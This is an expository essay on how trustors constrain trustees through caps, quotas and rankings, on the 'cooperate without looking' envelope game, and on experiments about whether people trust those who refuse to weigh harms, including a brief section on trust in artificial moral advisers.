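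Offering the teacher a choice of grade lists, such as a generous one for good classes and a strict one for weak classes, does not help the school if she cares above all about giving high grades. She would choose the generous list every year, and the school could have picked the better of the two lists itself. Frankel's proof extends this argument to every more flexible arrangement.

To compare a ranking with a cap, suppose each student's right grade is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with the same squared loss as before. With two students, the school does best by giving the lower-ranked one 1/3 and the higher-ranked one 2/3. With N students, the average loss per student is 1/(6(N + 1)). For 19 students that is 0.0083, less than the 0.0087 from the best cap when the teacher's bias is 0.1. The school also no longer needs to know the teacher's bias.

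The school can allow more freedom if it also knows that the teacher would raise or lower every grade by the same amount, even if it doesn't know how much. It then only needs to fix the class average and can leave the individual grades to her. The loss falls to 1/(12N), where N is the number of students, so ten students are enough to reach 0.0083. But a fixed average would work badly if the teacher wanted to give everybody a B.

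Rankings require the trustee to see every case before deciding any of them, but a confidant usually hears secrets one at a time. In that situation, Frankel's best rule is a list of actions from which the trustee crosses one off after each case. Some of the benefit disappears because she has to act before she knows what is coming:

| | Two decisions | Three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, all cases seen first | 33% | 50% |
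| List of actions, one case at a time | 18.75% | 30.5% |
| Fixed average, all cases seen first | 50% | 67% |
| Fixed average, one case at a time | 25% | 38.9% |

The percentages show how much of the possible improvement over a single fixed action each rule achieves.

Taking cases one at a time can also create new disagreements. Suppose the confidant has one disclosure left and will hear one more secret after today's. The next secret is equally likely to be harmless, moderately dangerous or very dangerous, and his friend values warnings about these at 0, 1 and 10. If today's secret is moderately dangerous, she would save the disclosure, because a warning about the next one is worth 3.7 to her on average. He values the warnings at 0, 9 and 10, so he would use the disclosure now, because 9 is more than his average of 6.3. They disagree even though they rank the dangers in the same order. To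 rule this out, Frankel assumes that both parties also rank uncertain future cases in the same way.

Other researchers have extended the idea that a rule can ignore motives. Zhou (2025) gives general conditions under which a trustor who knows how often circumstances arise, but not the trustee's preferences, should base her rule only on what she knows. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) considers someone who acts on another person's advice. Her best rule is to set quotas for how often she takes each action and use the advice as well as she can within them, even if she knows neither what her adviser wants nor what evidence he could have gathered.

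### Rare dangers with high stakes

Suppose that only one secret in 1,000 involves a danger to somebody's life. Among 100 secrets, there is about a 90% chance that none does. If the confidant is allowed one disclosure, he will usually use it on gossip, and if he is allowed none, he can't give the warning that matters most. He would have to hear 10,000 secrets for the number of these dangers to be about as predictable, relative to its average, as the number of ordinary dangers in 100 secrets. He would then hear ten on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, but nobody hears that many secrets.

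A quota also counts a disclosure that saves a life the same as one that prevents an embarrassment. Frankel shows that a rule fixing the average can give more weight to important decisions, but the trustor has to know beforehand which decisions those are. The friend can't know this about secrets her confidant hasn't heard yet. She could exempt threats to life from the quota and have somebody verify each claimed threat, which would take little work if such cases were rare. Or she could let him exceed the quota if he accepts a penalty, as an escape clause does.

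### Changing frequencies

A quota can be wrong when circumstances change, however many cases it covers. A confidant who hears 100 secrets, 10% of which are expected to be dangerous, might be given a quota of 10 disclosures. If 20% turn out to be dangerous, he has to stay silent about half of the dangerous ones. If only 5% are, a quota of exactly 10 makes him leak five harmless secrets.

Small errors in setting a quota do limited damage. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate that if a quota underestimates patients' need for a drug by one percentage point, a doctor with many patients will give fewer than 2% of them the wrong medication. They also prove that no way of linking decisions offers a better guarantee against a mistaken estimate.

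If the confidant profits from disclosures, the friends cannot rely on his count of dangerous secrets to adjust his quota, because he will always report a high number. Ball and Kattwinkel show more generally that, except for trivial policies, no arrangement that links the decisions can produce the intended policy across a range of possible frequencies, even with an unlimited number of cases.

McGovern and colleagues find that if the trustor knows nothing about the frequencies and the decisions are sufficiently alike, she can do no better by linking them than by setting a separate limit for each one. In the worst case for her, every decision faces the same circumstances at once, as when all of a doctor's patients fall ill in an epidemic and he has no healthier patients to take medicine from. A quota can therefore make up for not knowing a trustee's motives only if the trustor knows something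 about his circumstances.

American quotas on controlled medicines show how harmful a rigid quota can be. According to Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (2026), the quotas leave no slack, so ordinary disruptions cause long shortages of injectable opioids and of stimulants for attention deficit disorder. Brookings also considers them the wrong tool for keeping drugs out of the illegal market, because diversion happens later, during prescribing and dispensing. The quotas restrict the supply of medicine rather than a doctor's choice of patients, so they illustrate only the harm of rigidity.

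### Trustees who prefer the wrong exceptions

A quota lets the trustee choose where to make exceptions, which is dangerous if he prefers to make them where they are least warranted. Suppose gossip sells for 5 and a warning is still worth 4 to the confidant. With a quota of 10 disclosures, he sells ten harmless secrets and gives no warning about the roughly ten dangerous ones. He handles only 80% of secrets properly, and confiding in him is worth nothing. If his friends banned disclosures, he would handle 90% properly and confiding would be worth 0.5.

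Leaving chance aside, a confidant with a quota of q disclosures, up to 10, handles 90 + q secrets in 100 properly if he prefers giving warnings, and 90 − q if he prefers selling gossip. A friend who isn't sure which kind she has should allow all ten disclosures if she thinks he more likely prefers warnings, and none if she thinks he more likely prefers gossip. Allowing five is never better than both of these options.

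Frankel's worst-case guarantee assumes that both parties want higher actions in the same circumstances, so it doesn't cover the confidant who prefers gossip. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that quotas can approximate a policy over many cases only if the policy meets the monotonicity condition that Luo and Wolitzky apply to reputations. Payments that depended only on the trustee's reports wouldn't widen the range of policies the trustor could achieve.

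Payments that depend on a check of the facts can do more. With the earlier bond of 4 and the fallible tribunal to judge his claims, a warning is worth slightly more to him than gossip, so he uses his ten disclosures on warnings first. Without the quota, he would disclose everything even with the bond.

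## Whom people trust in experiments

Caps and quotas work only if someone sets them and keeps count. People choosing a friend or business partner rarely have anyone to do this, so they rely on small signs, such as whether the person asks what a favour will involve before agreeing to it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people put more trust in those who refuse to make such calculations, and whether that trust is justified.

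### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, observe that people like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and are wary of one who first asks how many pages it has. Their envelope game shows when such wariness makes sense. Adapted to the confidant, each month goes like this:

1. An envelope arrives containing the price he could get for his friend's secret. The price is 4 with probability 0.75 and 20 with probability 0.25.
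2. He opens the envelope or leaves it sealed.
3. He keeps the secret, which is worth 1 to him and 1 to her, or he sells it. If he sells, he gets whatever price the envelope contains and she loses 4.
4. She sees whether he opened the envelope and what he did with the secret. Then she ends the friendship or continues it. If she continues, there is another month with probability 0.9.

A friendship in which he always keeps her secrets is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, to him. If he opens the envelope and finds 20, he will sell, because 20 is more than the friendship is worth. A friend who tolerates this gains 1 in three months out of four and loses 4 in the fourth, an average of −0.25 a month, so she would be better off without him.

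Now suppose she leaves as soon as he opens an envelope. If he is going to lose her anyway, he may as well sell, but on average that brings him only 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20, or 8. This is less than 10, so he leaves the envelope sealed and keeps the secret. In general, write a for what he gets each month by keeping secrets, w for the chance of another month, and p for the chance of the low price. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

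a / (1 − w) ≥ p × (low price) + (1 − p) × (high price).

If he could look, he would keep every secret only if a / (1 − w) were at least as large as the high price. With the other numbers unchanged, not looking therefore matters when the high price is between 10 and 28. Below 10 he would keep the secret even if he knew the price, and above 28 he would sell it without opening the envelope.

She has to be willing to leave if he looks, not only if he sells her secret. If she left only after a sale, he could open every envelope, keep quiet when he found 4 and sell when he found 20, which would be worth about 17.7 to him. Her threat to leave a man who has looked but kept her secret is believable if she expects him to look again, because he will eventually find 20 and sell.

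Players don't have to work any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated two populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of a. The three stable outcomes were cooperating without looking, cooperating after looking, and not cooperating at all. Cooperating without looking lasted only if enough trustors stopped dealing with people who looked. In the confidant's case, about 64% of friends would have to do this. With fewer, opening the envelope and selling at 20 would bring the confidant a higher payoff than leaving it sealed.

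The confidant in this game is an opportunist with no loyalty to his friend. She can trust him only because he has kept himself from learning when betraying her would benefit him. This is closer to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast than to good character. It also depends on nobody being able to look while appearing not to, an assumption Hoffman and colleagues state openly. They defend it by pointing out that people who deliberate take longer, ask questions, and sometimes blush or stammer. This defence is weaker when the friend and the confidant communicate in writing, because he can read every offer at his leisure and then answer her at once.

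Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, showed that looking can matter even in a single encounter. In their game, the trustor sees whether the trustee has looked, then decides whether to go ahead before he acts. Suppose that keeping a secret is worth 1 to the confidant, that selling it usually brings him nothing but sometimes brings 4, and that his friend gains 1 or loses 4 as before. If at least 80% of offers are worthless, she confides in him even if he looks, because he keeps the secret often enough. Between 75% and 80%, she confides only if he doesn't look. Below 75%, he would sell the secret even if he didn't look, so she doesn't confide in him.

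That range is narrow, but it widens as betrayal becomes more harmful. If she lost 9 instead of 4 from a betrayal, she would object to looking whenever worthless offers made up between 75% and 90% of cases. Hilbe and colleagues add that trustors have most reason to object when the temptation is largest in the cases where a betrayal would hurt them most. If a buyer would pay a lot for a secret, its owner probably badly wants it kept, so confidants may face their largest temptations in those cases.

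### Looking at one's own costs and at other people's

The envelope contains only what the trustee would gain by defecting. Hoffman and colleagues therefore distinguish between weighing harm to others, which people want a decision-maker to do, and weighing his own interests, which they don't. For example, people want a politician to think carefully about casualties before he invades another country, but not about his chances of re-election.

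The weighing agent is like someone who receives two envelopes, one containing the buyer's price and the other describing any danger to a third party. He opens only the one about the danger, and the model does not penalize him for that. His difficulty is that his friend must be able to see which envelope he opened. If he asks her, "Who else would want to know this?", he may be looking for someone in danger or for a buyer.

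The absolute agent can leave both envelopes sealed, which is easier to observe. But Hoffman and colleagues don't recommend this for society as a whole. They argue that someone who refuses even to consider a forbidden trade-off benefits from looking trustworthy, while other people are worse off because nobody considered it. The third party whom the absolute agent doesn't warn is one of those people.

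### People who help without checking the cost

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, took the idea to the laboratory. Their participants could help somebody else at a cost to themselves. In one experiment they could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding, and in the other the researchers measured how long they spent considering it. Jordan and colleagues reported three results:

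- Participants were more likely to help without calculating when observers could see how they had decided.
- Observers trusted the uncalculating helpers more than the calculating ones.
- The uncalculating helpers really were more trustworthy.

An attempt to replicate this work failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 experiments from a set of 41 that *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018. They chose most of the 26 because a betting market of social scientists rated them most or least likely to replicate, and drew two at random, including Jordan's. The replication of Jordan's experiment had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original analysis. The team chose sample sizes to give each replication a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. The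 team found no significant effect in the original direction, and the entry for *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure.

But Holzmeister and colleagues tested only the result they judged most central to each paper, and they warn against applying the outcome to a paper's other results. The failed replication is therefore direct evidence against only one of Jordan's three findings, since the other two were not retested. Fourteen of the 26 replications succeeded, so failure was not unusual.

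Engeler and Raihani (2024) later tested these findings separately in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. They planned each experiment around 1,306 people who decided whether to act and 1,306 observers who then decided how much money to entrust to them. They again found that helping without checking the cost was a sign of trustworthiness, but the evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed. If both results are right, observers make only partial use of a helpful clue to who is trustworthy.

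Engeler and Raihani also studied people who could pay to punish somebody for cheating a stranger. Whether punishers had checked the cost gave observers no useful information about them, but among people who declined to punish, those who hadn't checked were more trustworthy. Punishment harms someone, so a little hesitation may reflect concern for that person.

Engeler and Raihani then let participants check how much their decision would affect the other person, which is closer to what a weighing agent does. They expected observers to distrust a helper who checked and to trust a punisher who checked. The results for punishment were inconclusive. For helping, checking affected observers' views of people who didn't help more than their views of people who did. The evidence that people object to someone who weighs his own costs is therefore mixed, and there is hardly any evidence that they object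 to someone who weighs the consequences for others.

### Sacrificing one person to save five

Most experiments on trust and moral rules use trolley dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) ran the best-known series, reported in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. Their American participants read what another person had said about a dilemma, then rated that person or played a trust game in which they could send him any share of a small sum.

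In the main dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and Adam can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. A refuser said Adam shouldn't push, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". An accepter said he should, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". Philosophers call the first kind of judgement deontological and the second consequentialist.

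The first study, with 195 participants, asked only for ratings. People rated the refuser as more moral and more trustworthy than the accepter, by slightly more than one standard deviation in each case. That is a large difference by the standards of psychology. The studies that included a trust game and reported the share of money sent came out as follows:

| Study | Dilemma | Participants | Sent to refuser | Sent to accepter | Chose refuser as partner |
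|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| 1c | Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| 3 | Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| 4a | Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% | No significant preference |
| 5a | Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% | 41% |

Study 1c is the most convincing of the footbridge studies. It used real money, and each participant met only a refuser or only an accepter, so nobody could guess that the experimenters wanted a comparison. The difference of 19 percentage points was equal to 0.46 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen participant who had met the refuser would have sent more than a randomly chosen participant who had met the accepter a little over 60% of the time. Everett and colleagues later repeated this comparison with 377 people and found a smaller but still significant difference of 0.31 standard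 deviations.

Participants in Study 1c expected the refuser to return 28% of what he received and the accepter 21%. This 7-point gap is much smaller than the gap in what they sent. Perhaps a slight difference in expectations is enough to make many people send their money instead of keeping it, or perhaps participants also sent money to the refuser because they approved of him.

### When visible reluctance helps

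People might dislike the accepter because he seems to feel nothing about the man on the bridge. To test this, Everett and colleagues told 292 participants in Study 2 that the other person had found his decision either very easy or very difficult. People judged the accepter about half a standard deviation more moral when he had found the decision difficult than when he had found it easy. The difficulty of the decision didn't significantly change how moral they judged the refuser to be.

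The effect on trust was weaker. Participants rated the reluctant accepter as slightly, but not significantly, more trustworthy than the one who found it easy. They ranked the reluctant accepter higher as a possible partner but didn't send him significantly more money. With only about 73 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the amount sent. Still, a weighing agent shouldn't count on winning trust by showing how much his decisions trouble him.

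### What people dislike about the accepter

Pushing a man to his death is a violent assault, and people might simply avoid anyone who approves of one. So in Study 3, Adam pulls a switch that opens a trapdoor under the stranger. Participants still sent more to the refuser, but the gap was 11 points, compared with 23 in the otherwise identical Study 1b. This suggests that the violence explains only part of the preference.

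Study 4 used a different switch, which diverts the trolley onto a side track where it kills one worker instead of five. Adam still causes one death to prevent five, but he no longer uses anyone's body to stop the trolley. In Study 4a the refuser lost his advantage, and the accepter received slightly more money, though the difference was not significant. In the larger Study 4b, with 740 participants, 70% of those who read about the footbridge chose the refuser as a partner, but 64% of those who read about the switch chose the accepter.

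The switch results count against the view that people distrust anyone who weighs lives against each other, because the accepter in the switch case does so. Everett and colleagues conclude that people distrust those who would use a person as a mere means, as the accepter is willing to do in the footbridge and trapdoor cases.

Study 5a used a dilemma that put the absolute rule at a disadvantage. A soldier is caught in an enemy trap, and his leader can't free him. The enemy will torture him to death, and he begs not to be left behind. The refuser said the leader shouldn't kill him because killing people is just wrong, the same reason as in the footbridge case. The accepter said it was acceptable to kill someone to reduce that person's suffering. Participants rated the refuser as the more moral of the two, but they sent the accepter 64% of their money and the refuser 51%, and 59% preferred the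 accepter as a partner.

So the man who kept to his rule did worse here than the man who made an exception. The exception served the person the rule normally protects, as it would if the confidant told paramedics which pills his unconscious friend had taken. Everett and colleagues admit that the accepter's reason was ambiguous. He could have been respecting the soldier's wishes or trying to reduce suffering, and participants may have liked him for either reason.

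None of these accepters is quite a weighing agent. The man on the footbridge who says "It is better to save five lives rather than one" is giving no weight to any duty not to kill, so he resembles someone who always acts for the best. A weighing agent might count an intentional killing as far worse than a death he fails to prevent. He would then refuse to push the stranger but agree to divert the trolley, matching the preferred partner's answers in both cases. Everett and colleagues showed participants only one answer from each person, so the participants couldn't have noticed such a pattern.

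### Agreement with the participant's own view

Most participants would not have pushed the stranger, so they may have trusted the refuser because he agreed with them. In Study 1c, 72% of participants were refusers and 74% chose a refuser as their partner, which is about what we would expect if everyone chose someone who agreed with them.

Everett and colleagues reply that the minority, the participants who would have pushed the stranger, did not behave that way. These participants showed no preference in the ratings or in the money they sent, and in Study 1b they expected a refuser to return more than an accepter would. But if a general liking for refusers and a liking for people who agree with oneself simply add up, the two must be equally strong to cancel out among accepters. Agreement would then account for half of the preference among refusers, so it may matter quite a lot even on Everett's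 own figures.

The minority was also small, at about 40 people in Study 1c, half of whom met each kind of partner. With 20 people in each group, an experiment reliably detects only very large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations. The minority might therefore have had a moderate preference in either direction, despite the finding of "no preference."

Dries Bostyn, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and Arne Roets tested this on a wider range of dilemmas in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023). They varied five features, such as whether the harm was fatal and whether it came from acting or failing to act. These features had some effect on whom people trusted, but the participant's own moral preference had a much larger effect. Both refusers and accepters favoured people who shared their preference.

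This counts against reading the footbridge result as evidence that people generally distrust those who weigh harms against benefits. The refuser's advantage depends partly on how many people in the sample would also refuse, and it could disappear among people who mostly agree with the accepter. The same finding suggests that a trustor who accepts the confidant's reasons for making exceptions will trust him more readily than one who thinks secrets must always be kept.

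### Predictability

Another explanation, which bears more directly on the weighing agent, is predictability. A person who never kills is easy to predict, whereas one who kills when doing so would save more lives might do almost anything in a situation he hasn't yet described. *The search for predictable moral partners* (Martin Harry Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of this idea with nearly 2,000 Americans and a small group of the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Both groups judged a person who accepts such killing to be less predictable and less moral than one who refuses.

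When Turpin and colleagues made the accepter's conduct seem more predictable, the refuser lost his moral advantage. If that result holds up, people objected partly to not knowing what the accepter would do. A published method addresses that objection. But Turpin and colleagues measured moral judgements, and Study 2 of Everett's series shows that an agent can improve people's moral opinion of him without getting any more of their money.

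Trust in leaders who add up benefits and harms also depends on whether they are prepared to harm some people for the sake of others or to help people outside their own country. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett and a large international team asked almost 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders who took different sides in public health dilemmas during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study tested two utilitarian beliefs separately. Participants trusted leaders less if they would sacrifice some people to save more, but trusted them more if they gave equal weight to everyone's welfare, for instance by sending medicine wherever in the world it would do most good.

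### Whether refusers are better partners

The results so far show whom people trust. Trusting refusers more makes sense if refusers betray trust less often than other people do. If they don't, hearing what the confidant would do on a footbridge shouldn't change the friend's estimate that her secret is 75% safe, and she should still keep it to herself.

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*, repeated Everett's comparison and confirmed that people trust refusers more. FORRT's entry on *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists the replication as a success. Bostyn and Roets also found that refusers cooperated more than accepters in a public goods game, in which everyone decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Refusers didn't cooperate more in the trust game, even though people had sent them more money in it.

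Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) reached a less favourable conclusion using the trapdoor dilemma. They measured how much money people returned in a trust game and how much they gave to strangers when they had nothing to gain. Other participants expected refusers to return and give more than accepters, but refusers returned and gave no more than accepters did.

One reason for the gap may be that answers to imaginary dilemmas predict conduct poorly. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told students in a laboratory that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse. No mouse received a shock. About 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the students who only imagined the situation said they would. Students' answers to a set of ordinary trolley dilemmas didn't predict whether they would press the button.

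Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Luca Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, asked whether people have a stable moral type. They gave the same people six tasks that set good results against some rule or duty, including a trolley dilemma with real consequences. Depending on the task, between 20% and 44% of choices went against the best result. But people who put the duty first in one task were no more likely to do so in the others, and choices in the trolley task did not predict choices in any of the others. Participants were fairly consistent in how generous they were when their own money was at stake, but their generosity was unrelated to whether they favoured duties or results.

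If Bénabou and colleagues are right, "absolute agent" and "weighing agent" may describe decisions better than they describe most people. The friend would then learn little about how her confidant treats secrets from his views on trolleys, and more from how he behaves when keeping his word goes against his interests. Helping without checking the cost is a sign of that kind, which may be why it proved to be a sign of trustworthiness in Engeler and Raihani's study, while trolley answers did not in Capraro's. The two findings are compatible, because a person can help without checking the cost to himself and still think it right to save five people rather than one.

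People's preference for refusers could still be justified when the stakes are high, but none of these experiments gives any evidence for this. They used small sums, so no participant had much to gain by cheating. An absolute rule is most valuable when the temptation is unusually large, as it was for the confidant with an offer of 100. Refusers and accepters might therefore behave alike over thirty cents and differently over someone's life savings. Bénabou's results make such a difference less likely, because they suggest that few people apply one principle across different situations.

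### Artificial advisers

Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) extended the comparison to computer systems that give moral advice, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advice rested on utilitarian principles. Participants expected an artificial adviser to be utilitarian, and even those who agreed with its advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

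That last result resembles the problem of predictability, because one piece of good advice did not persuade participants that they knew how the system would decide the next case. An artificial adviser that weighs consequences must therefore overcome both people's wariness of machines and their wariness of accepters.

People can have these attitudes and still like the advice itself. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Both sources discussed the details of a reader's problem at some length, whereas the accepters in trolley experiments get one sentence to explain themselves. Perhaps weighing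 bothers people less when they can follow it.

A well-reasoned answer doesn't show that the next one will be consistent with it. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found in 2023 that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants who read one of its answers moved towards its recommendation, even if they knew that it came from a chatbot. Each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't notice the inconsistency. Newer systems may be more consistent, but a user would need to see many answers to find out.

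### The missing experiment

No experiment described here includes an agent with a published, consistent method and a long record of applying it. Participants learn one opinion or see one act, then decide whether to trust a stranger. They don't know the stranger's threshold and can't check whether he respected it last time.

The trustees in the trolley experiments haven't promised the participant anything. If a trustee refuses to push one person off a footbridge to save others, the participant still has to guess whether he will return her money. Someone choosing between a confidant who says he will never reveal her secret and one who says he will weigh the reasons for revealing it has more to go on, because each has told her what he will do. In the experiments on promises, such statements affected trust even when they cost nothing to make, but the experiments did not compare promises that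 have exceptions with promises that have none.

A better test would give every participant the same number of rounds with one of several trustees. One trustee would have promised never to disclose, and another would have published a threshold and the facts that count towards it. Some participants who met the trustee with the threshold would see a verified reason after each disclosure, while others would see only the disclosure. An opportunist would imitate each trustee in some games. Based on the earlier case counts, thirty rounds would be about enough for participants who saw verified reasons, but not for those who saw only the disclosures.

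Such an experiment would need about 164 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, the size that Everett and colleagues found in their larger footbridge sample. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 650 in each group. Showing that people trust a weighing agent as much as an absolute one would probably take even more, because the researchers would have to rule out every difference large enough to matter.
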